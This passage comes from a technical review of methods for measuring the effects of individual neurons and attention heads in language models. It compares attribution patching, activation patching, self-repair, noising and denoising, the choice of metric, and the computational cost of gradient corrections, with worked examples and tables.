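$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. This is an indirect effect that opposes the direct one. Cancellation is self-repair that is nearly complete. When it happens, even activation patching gives a total effect close to zero, so improving the gradient estimate cannot make the neuron look important.

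Some of this repair needs no response from later layers. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of it to the final normalisation, which amplifies the rest of the residual stream when removing a head makes the stream shorter. With $S$ and $S'$ as the denominator before and after, the change for a head in the last layer is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\tfrac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \tfrac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

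Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A single neuron changes the denominator less than a head does, but its direct effect is also smaller, so the proportion repaired is not necessarily smaller.

Self-repair also varies a lot from token to token. It sometimes exceeds the direct effect, in which case removing a helpful head improves the prediction. A researcher therefore can't recover direct effects by multiplying total effects by a constant.

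These measurements concern layers and heads. They involve neurons mainly as a cause of repair, part of which Rushing and Nanda trace to a small set of MLP neurons that differs between prompts. The best evidence that later layers also compensate for single neurons is the pair of neurons in Pythia-12B whose direct effects were more than five times their total effects.

Self-repair can make both a component and its backup seem less important than they are. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the task of completing a sentence with the right name in GPT-2 Small, where three "name mover" heads write the answer. Removing all three lowers the logit margin between the right and wrong names from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight documented backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

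Gong and colleagues tested whether different scores could pick out the eight backups. The results below give the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance:

| Score used to rank the heads | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact effect of removing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 |
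| Growth in a head's exact effect once the name movers are gone | 0.941 |

The exact single-head effects did no better than attribution patching, so making the gradient match them more closely wouldn't reveal the backups. Estimating the growth with AtP\*, once with the name movers in place and once without, scored 0.938, so a gradient was accurate enough here when applied to the right comparison. But the method requires knowing the main components in advance, and Gong and colleagues tested it only on heads.

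### Replacement from a prompt, zero or the mean

Kramár and colleagues define a neuron's true effect by replacing its activation with the one from a contrasting prompt. This rules out zero and mean ablation (setting an activation to zero or to its average), because the model may never produce those values. Rushing and Nanda compared replacements for an attention head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation denominator shrank on 91% of these tokens when they used the head's output from other text, on 99% when they used its mean output, and on all of them when they used zero. Zero may be less artificial for a neuron than for a head, because a GELU neuron outputs almost exactly zero when it is switched off.

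The replacement value also affects which components look like backups. Gong and colleagues remove heads by zeroing them. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies the same task and model but uses replacement values from a contrasting prompt. With these values, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were in place, though another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. The two studies also measure the output differently, so the replacement value may not explain the whole disagreement.

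Even with perfect measurements, replacement and removal measure different effects. If a neuron is equally active on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, replacing its value with the one from the other prompt changes nothing, but setting it to zero might stop the model from naming any country. Replacement helps explain why the model outputs "Spain" and not "China", while removal helps show what the model needs in order to answer at all.

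Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out this difference for a simplified model. Each component adds $\beta_i\,\alpha_i$ to a score, where $\alpha_i$ depends on the prompt and $\beta_i$ is fixed, and the sign of the score determines the decision. Running prompt B and intervening on component $i$ changes the score by

$$\text{replace with the value from A: } \beta_i\left[\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)\right], \qquad \text{remove: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B).$$

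Neither quantity limits the other. Khemais proves that every single replacement can flip the decision while no single removal does. Suppose there are three components with $\beta_i = 1$, each with a value of −0.5 on prompt B and 1 on prompt A, and that the score also includes a constant 0.5:

| Intervention on prompt B | Score | Decision flips? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | |
| Replace one component with its value from A | 0.5 | Yes |
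| Remove one component | −0.5 | No |
| Remove all three | 0.5 | Yes |

Replacing any one component flips the decision, but removing any one leaves it unchanged. Nothing in the model compensates for the removed component, although the removal results alone look like self-repair. Approximation error doesn't explain the pattern either, because the score is linear and the gradient times the relevant change gives both effects exactly.

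Khemais found a similar split in a small transformer trained on an artificial recall task. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but editing the MLP's weights to remove the relevant directions left 57% of answers correct. Khemais tested a whole MLP in a toy model, and the theorem assumes that contributions are additive, so neither result shows how often single neurons in large models behave this way.

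### Noising and denoising

The true effect as defined so far comes from noising, which puts a contrasting activation into the clean prompt. Denoising puts the clean activation into the contrasting prompt. Suppose the metric depends on two neurons, A and B, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the contrasting one:

| Metric | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A |
|---|---|---|
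| A × B (both are needed) | −1 | 0 |
| A + B − A × B (either is enough) | 0 | 1 |

Noising misses neurons that can stand in for each other, and denoising misses neurons that only work together.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects exactly for every attention head, on several tasks and models. They count an effect as positive when the clean activation helps. The gap between the noising and denoising effects is then

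$$\text{noising} - \text{denoising} = \delta^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_{\text{rest}},$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the component's output, $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar{H}$ is an average of the metric's second derivatives. For a single neuron, both the gap and the effect itself shrink roughly in proportion to $\delta$. A neuron's small size, which makes the linear estimate accurate, therefore doesn't make the two targets agree. Choosing more similar prompts does, because it reduces $\delta_{\text{rest}}$.

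The results for GPT-2 Small fit this. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On name completion, the correlation was 0.919 when the contrasting prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 XL, the correlation on the task of predicting a later year was only 0.10.

The choice between denoising and noising can greatly change a head's measured effect. Denoising gave the name mover L9H9 an effect of 2.575, the largest of any head, while noising gave it 0.294 and ranked it twelfth. But denoising gave almost no effect to the heads that detect a repeated name, because their clean outputs are of little use in the contrasting prompt, which contains no repeated name.

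A gradient computed on the clean prompt estimates the noising effect, and one computed on the contrasting prompt estimates the denoising effect. Averaging the two, as in the simple baseline that Hanna and colleagues compared with EAP-IG, combines estimates of two different effects. Published error figures may also be measured against different effects, since Zhang and Wang introduce activation patching as denoising while Kramár and colleagues use noising.

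### The choice of metric and average

The metric can also hide a neuron's effect. Suppose "Spain" and "France" each have a logit of 4, "China" has a logit of 2, and one neuron adds 2 to both "Spain" and "China". Removing the neuron leaves the logit difference between "Spain" and "China" unchanged, but the log-probability of "Spain" falls from −0.76 to −2.14 because the logit of "France" is now 2 higher than that of "Spain".

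Log-probability has the opposite weakness when the model is already confident. If only two tokens are plausible and the gap between their logits falls from 7 to 4, the logit difference changes by 3 but the log-probability changes by only 0.017. The logit difference is better for finding which neurons separate two given answers, and log-probability is better for finding which neurons make the right answer likely overall.

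Averaging over prompts adds another choice. Here are three neurons measured exactly on 100 prompt pairs:

| Neuron | Effects | Absolute value of the average | Average absolute value | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 on one pair, 0 on the others | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 |
| B | −0.05 on every pair | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | −0.5 on half the pairs, 0.5 on the rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

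A different neuron ranks first in each of the last three columns. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values after averaging for the true effect but before averaging for the estimate, so neuron C's estimate would count as a large overestimate even if the gradient were exact on every pair.

Neurons like A are the easiest to miss when neurons are ranked by average effect, because a neuron can be decisive on one prompt and still have a negligible average. Rushing and Nanda found that attention heads have large direct effects on only a few tokens, so they studied each head on the 2% of tokens where its effect was largest. A researcher who wants to explain a particular answer should rank neurons by their effect on that prompt, or at least record each neuron's largest effect alongside its average.

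### Why accurate effects need not yield a faithful circuit

Single-component effects don't add up when components interact. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced different groups of heads with their values from a contrasting prompt:

| Heads replaced | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the known circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
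| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing every head did less damage than replacing the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit help while it is working but push the output toward the wrong name once it is replaced, so even accurate measurements of individual effects aren't enough to predict this result.

By contrast, the first-order estimate for a group of neurons in one layer is always the sum of its members' estimates. *Whose Effect Is It?* uses this additivity to explain how part of a model's state can have a larger effect than the whole. To first order, this happens exactly when the rest of the state pushes the output in the opposite direction. The second-order interaction terms described earlier break this additivity. Zhang and Wang leave out these terms because they don't affect the ranking of single components, but the terms do affect how well a group performs.

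This explains how a method can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. On MIB, a 2025 mechanistic interpretability benchmark that tests circuits, GIM had a higher average faithfulness score than EAP-IG and the plain estimate. But it was usually less accurate than the plain estimate on single heads, so the MIB ranking is weak evidence about which method finds individual neurons with large effects.

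Artificial models with a known correct circuit provide only a limited test of effect estimates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such models, compiled from short programs for use in a benchmark. In 99 of them, noising and denoising agreed almost exactly for every component and input pair. A method could do well on such models without being tested on the interactions found in trained language models.

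### An experiment to compare the targets

To decide which target suits which purpose, researchers could rank neurons by several exact measurements and test how useful each ranking is. This is feasible in GPT-2 Small, which has 36,864 MLP neurons, counting each one once across all token positions. Noising, denoising and zeroing every neuron on 50 prompt pairs would take about 5.5 million forward passes, or 15 hours at a hundred passes a second. Measuring direct effects would need only the ordinary runs.

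For each target, the researchers would take the 50, 100 and 200 neurons with the largest effects and test them as a group on new prompts, in three ways:

- **Preserving the behaviour.** Every other MLP neuron takes its contrasting value. Does the model still give the right answer?
- **Stopping the behaviour.** Only the chosen neurons take their contrasting values. Does the right answer disappear?
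- **Producing the behaviour.** The chosen neurons' clean values go into the contrasting prompt. Does the answer change to the clean one?

Every ranking would use exact measurements, so any difference in performance would come from the choice of which effect to measure, not from gradient errors. The second test should also include a ranking made by removing the top 50 neurons and then measuring the rest again, as Gong and colleagues did with heads. If that ranking stopped the behaviour with far fewer neurons than the noising ranking did, even a perfect estimate of single-neuron effects would be an estimate of the wrong quantity for this purpose.

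## What each correction costs for the neurons it recovers

A correction should be compared with activation patching as well as with the plain estimate. The computation it uses could instead go into patching more neurons, and patching a neuron removes its error entirely. A correction's usefulness therefore depends on how many neurons it saves us from patching.

### Passes per prompt pair

The table below counts the passes each method needs on one prompt pair, for a model with $N$ neurons and $L$ layers. The counts include the runs that record the clean and contrasting activations, and assume each method reuses work across neurons wherever that doesn't change the result. The last column gives the total for Gemma-2-9B in forward passes, counting each backward pass as two, as Nanda did. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 602,112 neurons at each token position.

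| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total for Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching of every neuron | $N + 2$ | 0 | 602,114 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| RelP | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GradDrop | 2 | $L + 1$ | 88 |
| Integrated gradients, joint path, five points | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| Integrated gradients, separate paths, four points | $4N + 2$ | $4N$ | 7.2 million |
| Hessian correction, one step | 2 | $N + 1$ | 1.2 million |
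| Hessian correction, five steps | $4N + 2$ | $9N + 1$ | 13.2 million |
| Guided-AP, 256 checks per layer | $256L + 2$ | 1 | 10,756 |

GradDrop can take less computation than this. Removing a layer leaves the gradients in all later layers unchanged, so each extra backward pass can start at the removed layer instead of at the output. Kramár and colleagues calculate that reusing these gradients cuts the extra computation from $L$ backward passes to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$, which would lower Gemma's total from 88 to 47.

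Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per component for the Hessian correction, which is too many because all the neurons can share the first one. The second takes more computation than an ordinary backward pass, though, because it has to go back through the first backward pass as well as the forward pass.

These totals apply to one token position, or to patching each neuron at all positions together. Patching every neuron separately at each position of a 20-token prompt would take 12 million forward passes. The counts for attribution patching, RelP, GradDrop and the joint path wouldn't change.

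### Corrections that can't repay their computation

A correction lowers the cost of verified recall only if it moves the worst-ranked neuron that the researcher wants up by more places than the extra forward passes it takes. On Gemma, a joint path takes the equivalent of 12 more forward passes than the plain estimate, so it has to move that neuron up by more than 12 places. GradDrop has to move it up by more than 84 places, or more than 43 with reuse.

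Correcting every neuron separately with one Hessian step takes about 1.2 million extra forward passes. The list has only 602,112 places, so even a perfect ranking would recover fewer than one neuron per extra pass. Integrated gradients along separate paths and the five-step correction fall even further short of one neuron per pass.

Even for a few selected neurons, each correction takes at least twice as much computation as a check and still leaves some error. A check is one forward pass that produces all of the model's output scores, so it measures the neuron's effect on every metric, whereas a gradient-based correction must be repeated for each metric.

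By this standard, GradDrop can take little compute for each neuron it recovers. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so GradDrop took the equivalent of 72 extra forward passes on the city pair. It raised three neurons, an average of 24 passes each. In a list of about five million neurons, a badly ranked one can easily be thousands of places too low. But a researcher has to run the extra passes on every prompt, including those where the plain estimate has missed nothing.

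### How the 2026 papers count

Zhang and Wang say their method is the only second-order correction practical for models with 8 billion or more parameters. They compare it with integrated gradients along each attention head's own path. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so evaluating ten points on each head's path takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. They estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours.

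This leaves out the most important alternative, which is to patch the same 1,024 heads exactly. Exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, about a thirtieth of the computation for integrated gradients. If 25 GPU-days is right for integrated gradients, exact patching would take about 20 GPU-hours. Zhang and Wang must have done this for the models in their results, since they measure each method's error against the exact effects.

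The 25 GPU-days may also be far too high. Zhang and colleagues later timed four-point integrated gradients on 256 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, a slightly larger model, using the same type of GPU. Each point took about 0.07 seconds. At that speed, ten points for every head in Llama would take about 10 hours for 50 prompts and 40 hours for 200, the smallest and largest prompt sets used with Llama. Software and prompt length could explain part of the difference.

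Zhang and Wang's timings for the Hessian correction seem to come from both versions described earlier, one that uses a separate product for each head and one that uses a single product for all heads. The timings for small models fit the shared version. On Pythia-410M, for example, the correction took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

The timings for the largest models fit separate products better than a shared one. If the 2.4-hour run was Llama on 50 prompts, it took about 170 seconds per prompt, or 0.17 seconds per head. A shared product should take only seconds per prompt. This matters because a researcher can't get both the speed of the shared version and the accuracy of the separate one.

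Their timings for edges in GPT-2 are also hard to interpret, because the five-step correction took less time (4.5 seconds) than the one-step correction (5.8 seconds) despite requiring five times as many passes.

### Measured times on one GPU

Zhang and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they timed all the methods on the same hardware and included ranking, measurement and fitting. These are the average seconds per layer on Gemma-2-9B, over 30 prompts per task:

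| Method | Names | Facts | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| The same, then checking the largest estimates | 2.61 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| Checking in GradDrop order | 3.46 | 2.69 | 2.62 |
| Guided-AP | 2.69 | 1.30 | 1.64 |
| One-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 18.69 | 18.70 | 18.76 |
| Four-point integrated gradients for 256 neurons | 73.76 | 73.31 | 73.33 |
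| Five-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 169.23 | 169.15 | 169.68 |
| Activation patching of all 14,336 neurons | 125.24 | 53.43 | 69.23 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer exactly. On two of the three tasks, integrated gradients for 256 neurons also took longer than patching the whole layer. Despite the extra time, neither method gave better results than checking the largest estimates. On verb agreement, the total error was 0.924% after integrated gradients and 0.928% after the five-step correction, compared with 0.909% after checking the largest estimates.

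These times work out to 0.004 to 0.009 seconds for an exact check and about 0.07 seconds for a Hessian-vector product, which therefore takes 8 to 19 times as long. Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of about 15 in a separate test on attention heads. The pass counts suggest a ratio nearer two. Batching probably accounts for much of the difference, because in the test on heads they ran 16 checks at a time but only one Hessian-vector product. Better batching could reduce the ratio, but a product would still take longer than a check because it requires more computation.

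Computing gradients also takes more memory, so fewer copies of the prompt fit on the GPU at once. A forward pass without gradients can discard most of a layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs the values from all 42 layers, and a Hessian-vector product also needs a record of the first backward pass. Zhang and Wang keep this record but report no memory measurements.

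Storing the values for attribution patching takes little memory on short prompts. Each neuron needs a clean activation, a contrasting activation and a gradient, which take about 7 MB per token position for all of Gemma's neurons at 32-bit precision. A 1,024-token prompt needs about 7.4 GB. The model's weights take another 37 GB at the same precision, so together they nearly fill the 48 GB GPU used in these tests. Multiplying and discarding the values one layer at a time would avoid most of the storage beyond the weights.

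If the three layers that Zhang and colleagues measured are typical, patching every neuron in Gemma-2-9B would take 37 to 88 minutes per prompt on one GPU. Checking 256 neurons in every layer would take one to two minutes. Patching every neuron is therefore too slow to do routinely on many prompts, but feasible for a single important prompt.

### Guided-AP against further checking

Guided-AP is the one correction whose running time is close to that of plain checking. Zhang and colleagues set a target of 1% total error and compared it with checking as many of the largest estimates as necessary. These are the results on Gemma-2-9B, over 100 prompts per task:

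| Task | Guided-AP error | Guided-AP seconds per layer | Checks needed to reach 1% | Seconds per layer for those checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.94% | 2.08 | 2,416 | 16.37 |
| Facts | 1.20% | 1.30 | 5,664 | 21.84 |
| Verb agreement | 0.71% | 1.25 | 32 | 0.43 |

On names, Guided-AP was about eight times faster. On verb agreement, further checking was about three times faster. On facts, Guided-AP missed the target.

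The names result is the only case where Guided-AP met the target faster than checking did. With the two Qwen3 models included, there were nine combinations of model and task, each tested at targets of 2%, 1% and 0.5%. At 2%, checking was faster in all nine. At 1%, Guided-AP met the target in five combinations, and checking was faster in four of those. At 0.5%, Guided-AP never met the target.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how long checking takes to match the error Guided-AP reached. On Qwen3-32B, it took 5.9 to 14.7 times as long as Guided-AP. The two comparisons are compatible because the error from checking falls quickly at first and then very slowly. For verb agreement on that model, checking reached 1% error in 1.16 seconds per layer but needed 21 seconds to reach 0.66%. Guided-AP saves a lot of time for a researcher who needs roughly the accuracy it provides, but little or none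 for one who needs less accuracy. The saving doesn't help in a search for missed neurons, where the two methods did about equally well.

### Choosing a procedure

For a single prompt, the results support using attribution patching followed by as many checks as the available compute allows. Rankings from RelP and GradDrop are worth adding when the number of checks is large. On Gemma, the two rankings together take the equivalent of 86 extra forward passes, less than 1% of the computation for 256 checks per layer. With only 100 checks in total, adding both would nearly double the computation, and RelP alone would be the better choice.

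The more important drawback is that each neuron checked from a second list replaces one from the first. I would reserve perhaps a quarter of the checks for neurons that rank highly by RelP or GradDrop but not by the plain estimate. Nobody has tested this split, but it limits how many checks are wasted if the other rankings add nothing. I would not use corrections computed separately for each neuron in this search.

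Kramár and colleagues advise using the plain estimate when there are many prompts, and the pass counts support this. On 100 prompts, the estimates take the equivalent of 400 forward passes in total, while checking the top 256 neurons in the whole model on every prompt takes 25,600. The quality of the shortlist therefore matters much more than the time spent producing it.

Learning each component's error from earlier prompts is worthwhile only in very long analyses. In the tests on attention heads by Zhang and colleagues, the full setup took 384 to 1,050 seconds for each model and task. Over 100 prompts, using the same total computation to check more heads always worked better than learning from earlier prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, learned choices of which heads to check still showed no clear advantage. At 16 checks per prompt, they project that these choices would make up for the setup computation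 after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts. Correcting average effects would do so after about 500 to 2,700 prompts, in the cases where it helped. These projections may not hold for neurons.

When missing a neuron would be serious, the researcher should add the random-subset test described earlier, which bounds the size of any missed effect without relying on the gradient. At the speeds measured on Gemma, 10,000 subset runs would take about 40 to 90 seconds, and they can be spread over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues also advise running this test when confidence matters more than saving computation.

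If the limit stays too high, or if interactions make it hard to trust, the researcher can patch every neuron on a small sample of prompts. Ten prompts would take roughly 6 to 15 GPU-hours on Gemma. Patching them would also give a miss rate for the behaviour under study, which is more useful than one measured on another model or task.

### The missing comparison

None of the three studies behind these figures compares all the methods on post-activation neurons, at equal computation, by how many of the largest neurons each one finds. Each study has part of what is needed:

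- Kramár and colleagues used the right neurons and the right measure, but didn't test integrated gradients, RelP or a Hessian correction.
- Zhang and Wang tested the Hessian correction on post-activation neurons but measured recall only for attention heads.
- Zhang and colleagues timed most of the methods but compared them by total error, and applied the Hessian correction and integrated gradients only to neurons that already had large plain estimates. They also don't state whether they patched pre-activations or post-activations.

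The slowest part of such a comparison may already be done. Zhang and colleagues patched every neuron in three Gemma layers on 300 prompts, which takes about 21 GPU-hours at their measured speeds. If they patched post-activations, those exact effects could be used to score every method. Ranking the neurons with the plain estimate, RelP, GradDrop, a joint path and a shared Hessian-vector product would take only about as much computation as a hundred forward passes per prompt. For each ranking, researchers would then count the checks needed to find the ten and the hundred neurons with the largest effects, and add the computation used to produce the ranking.
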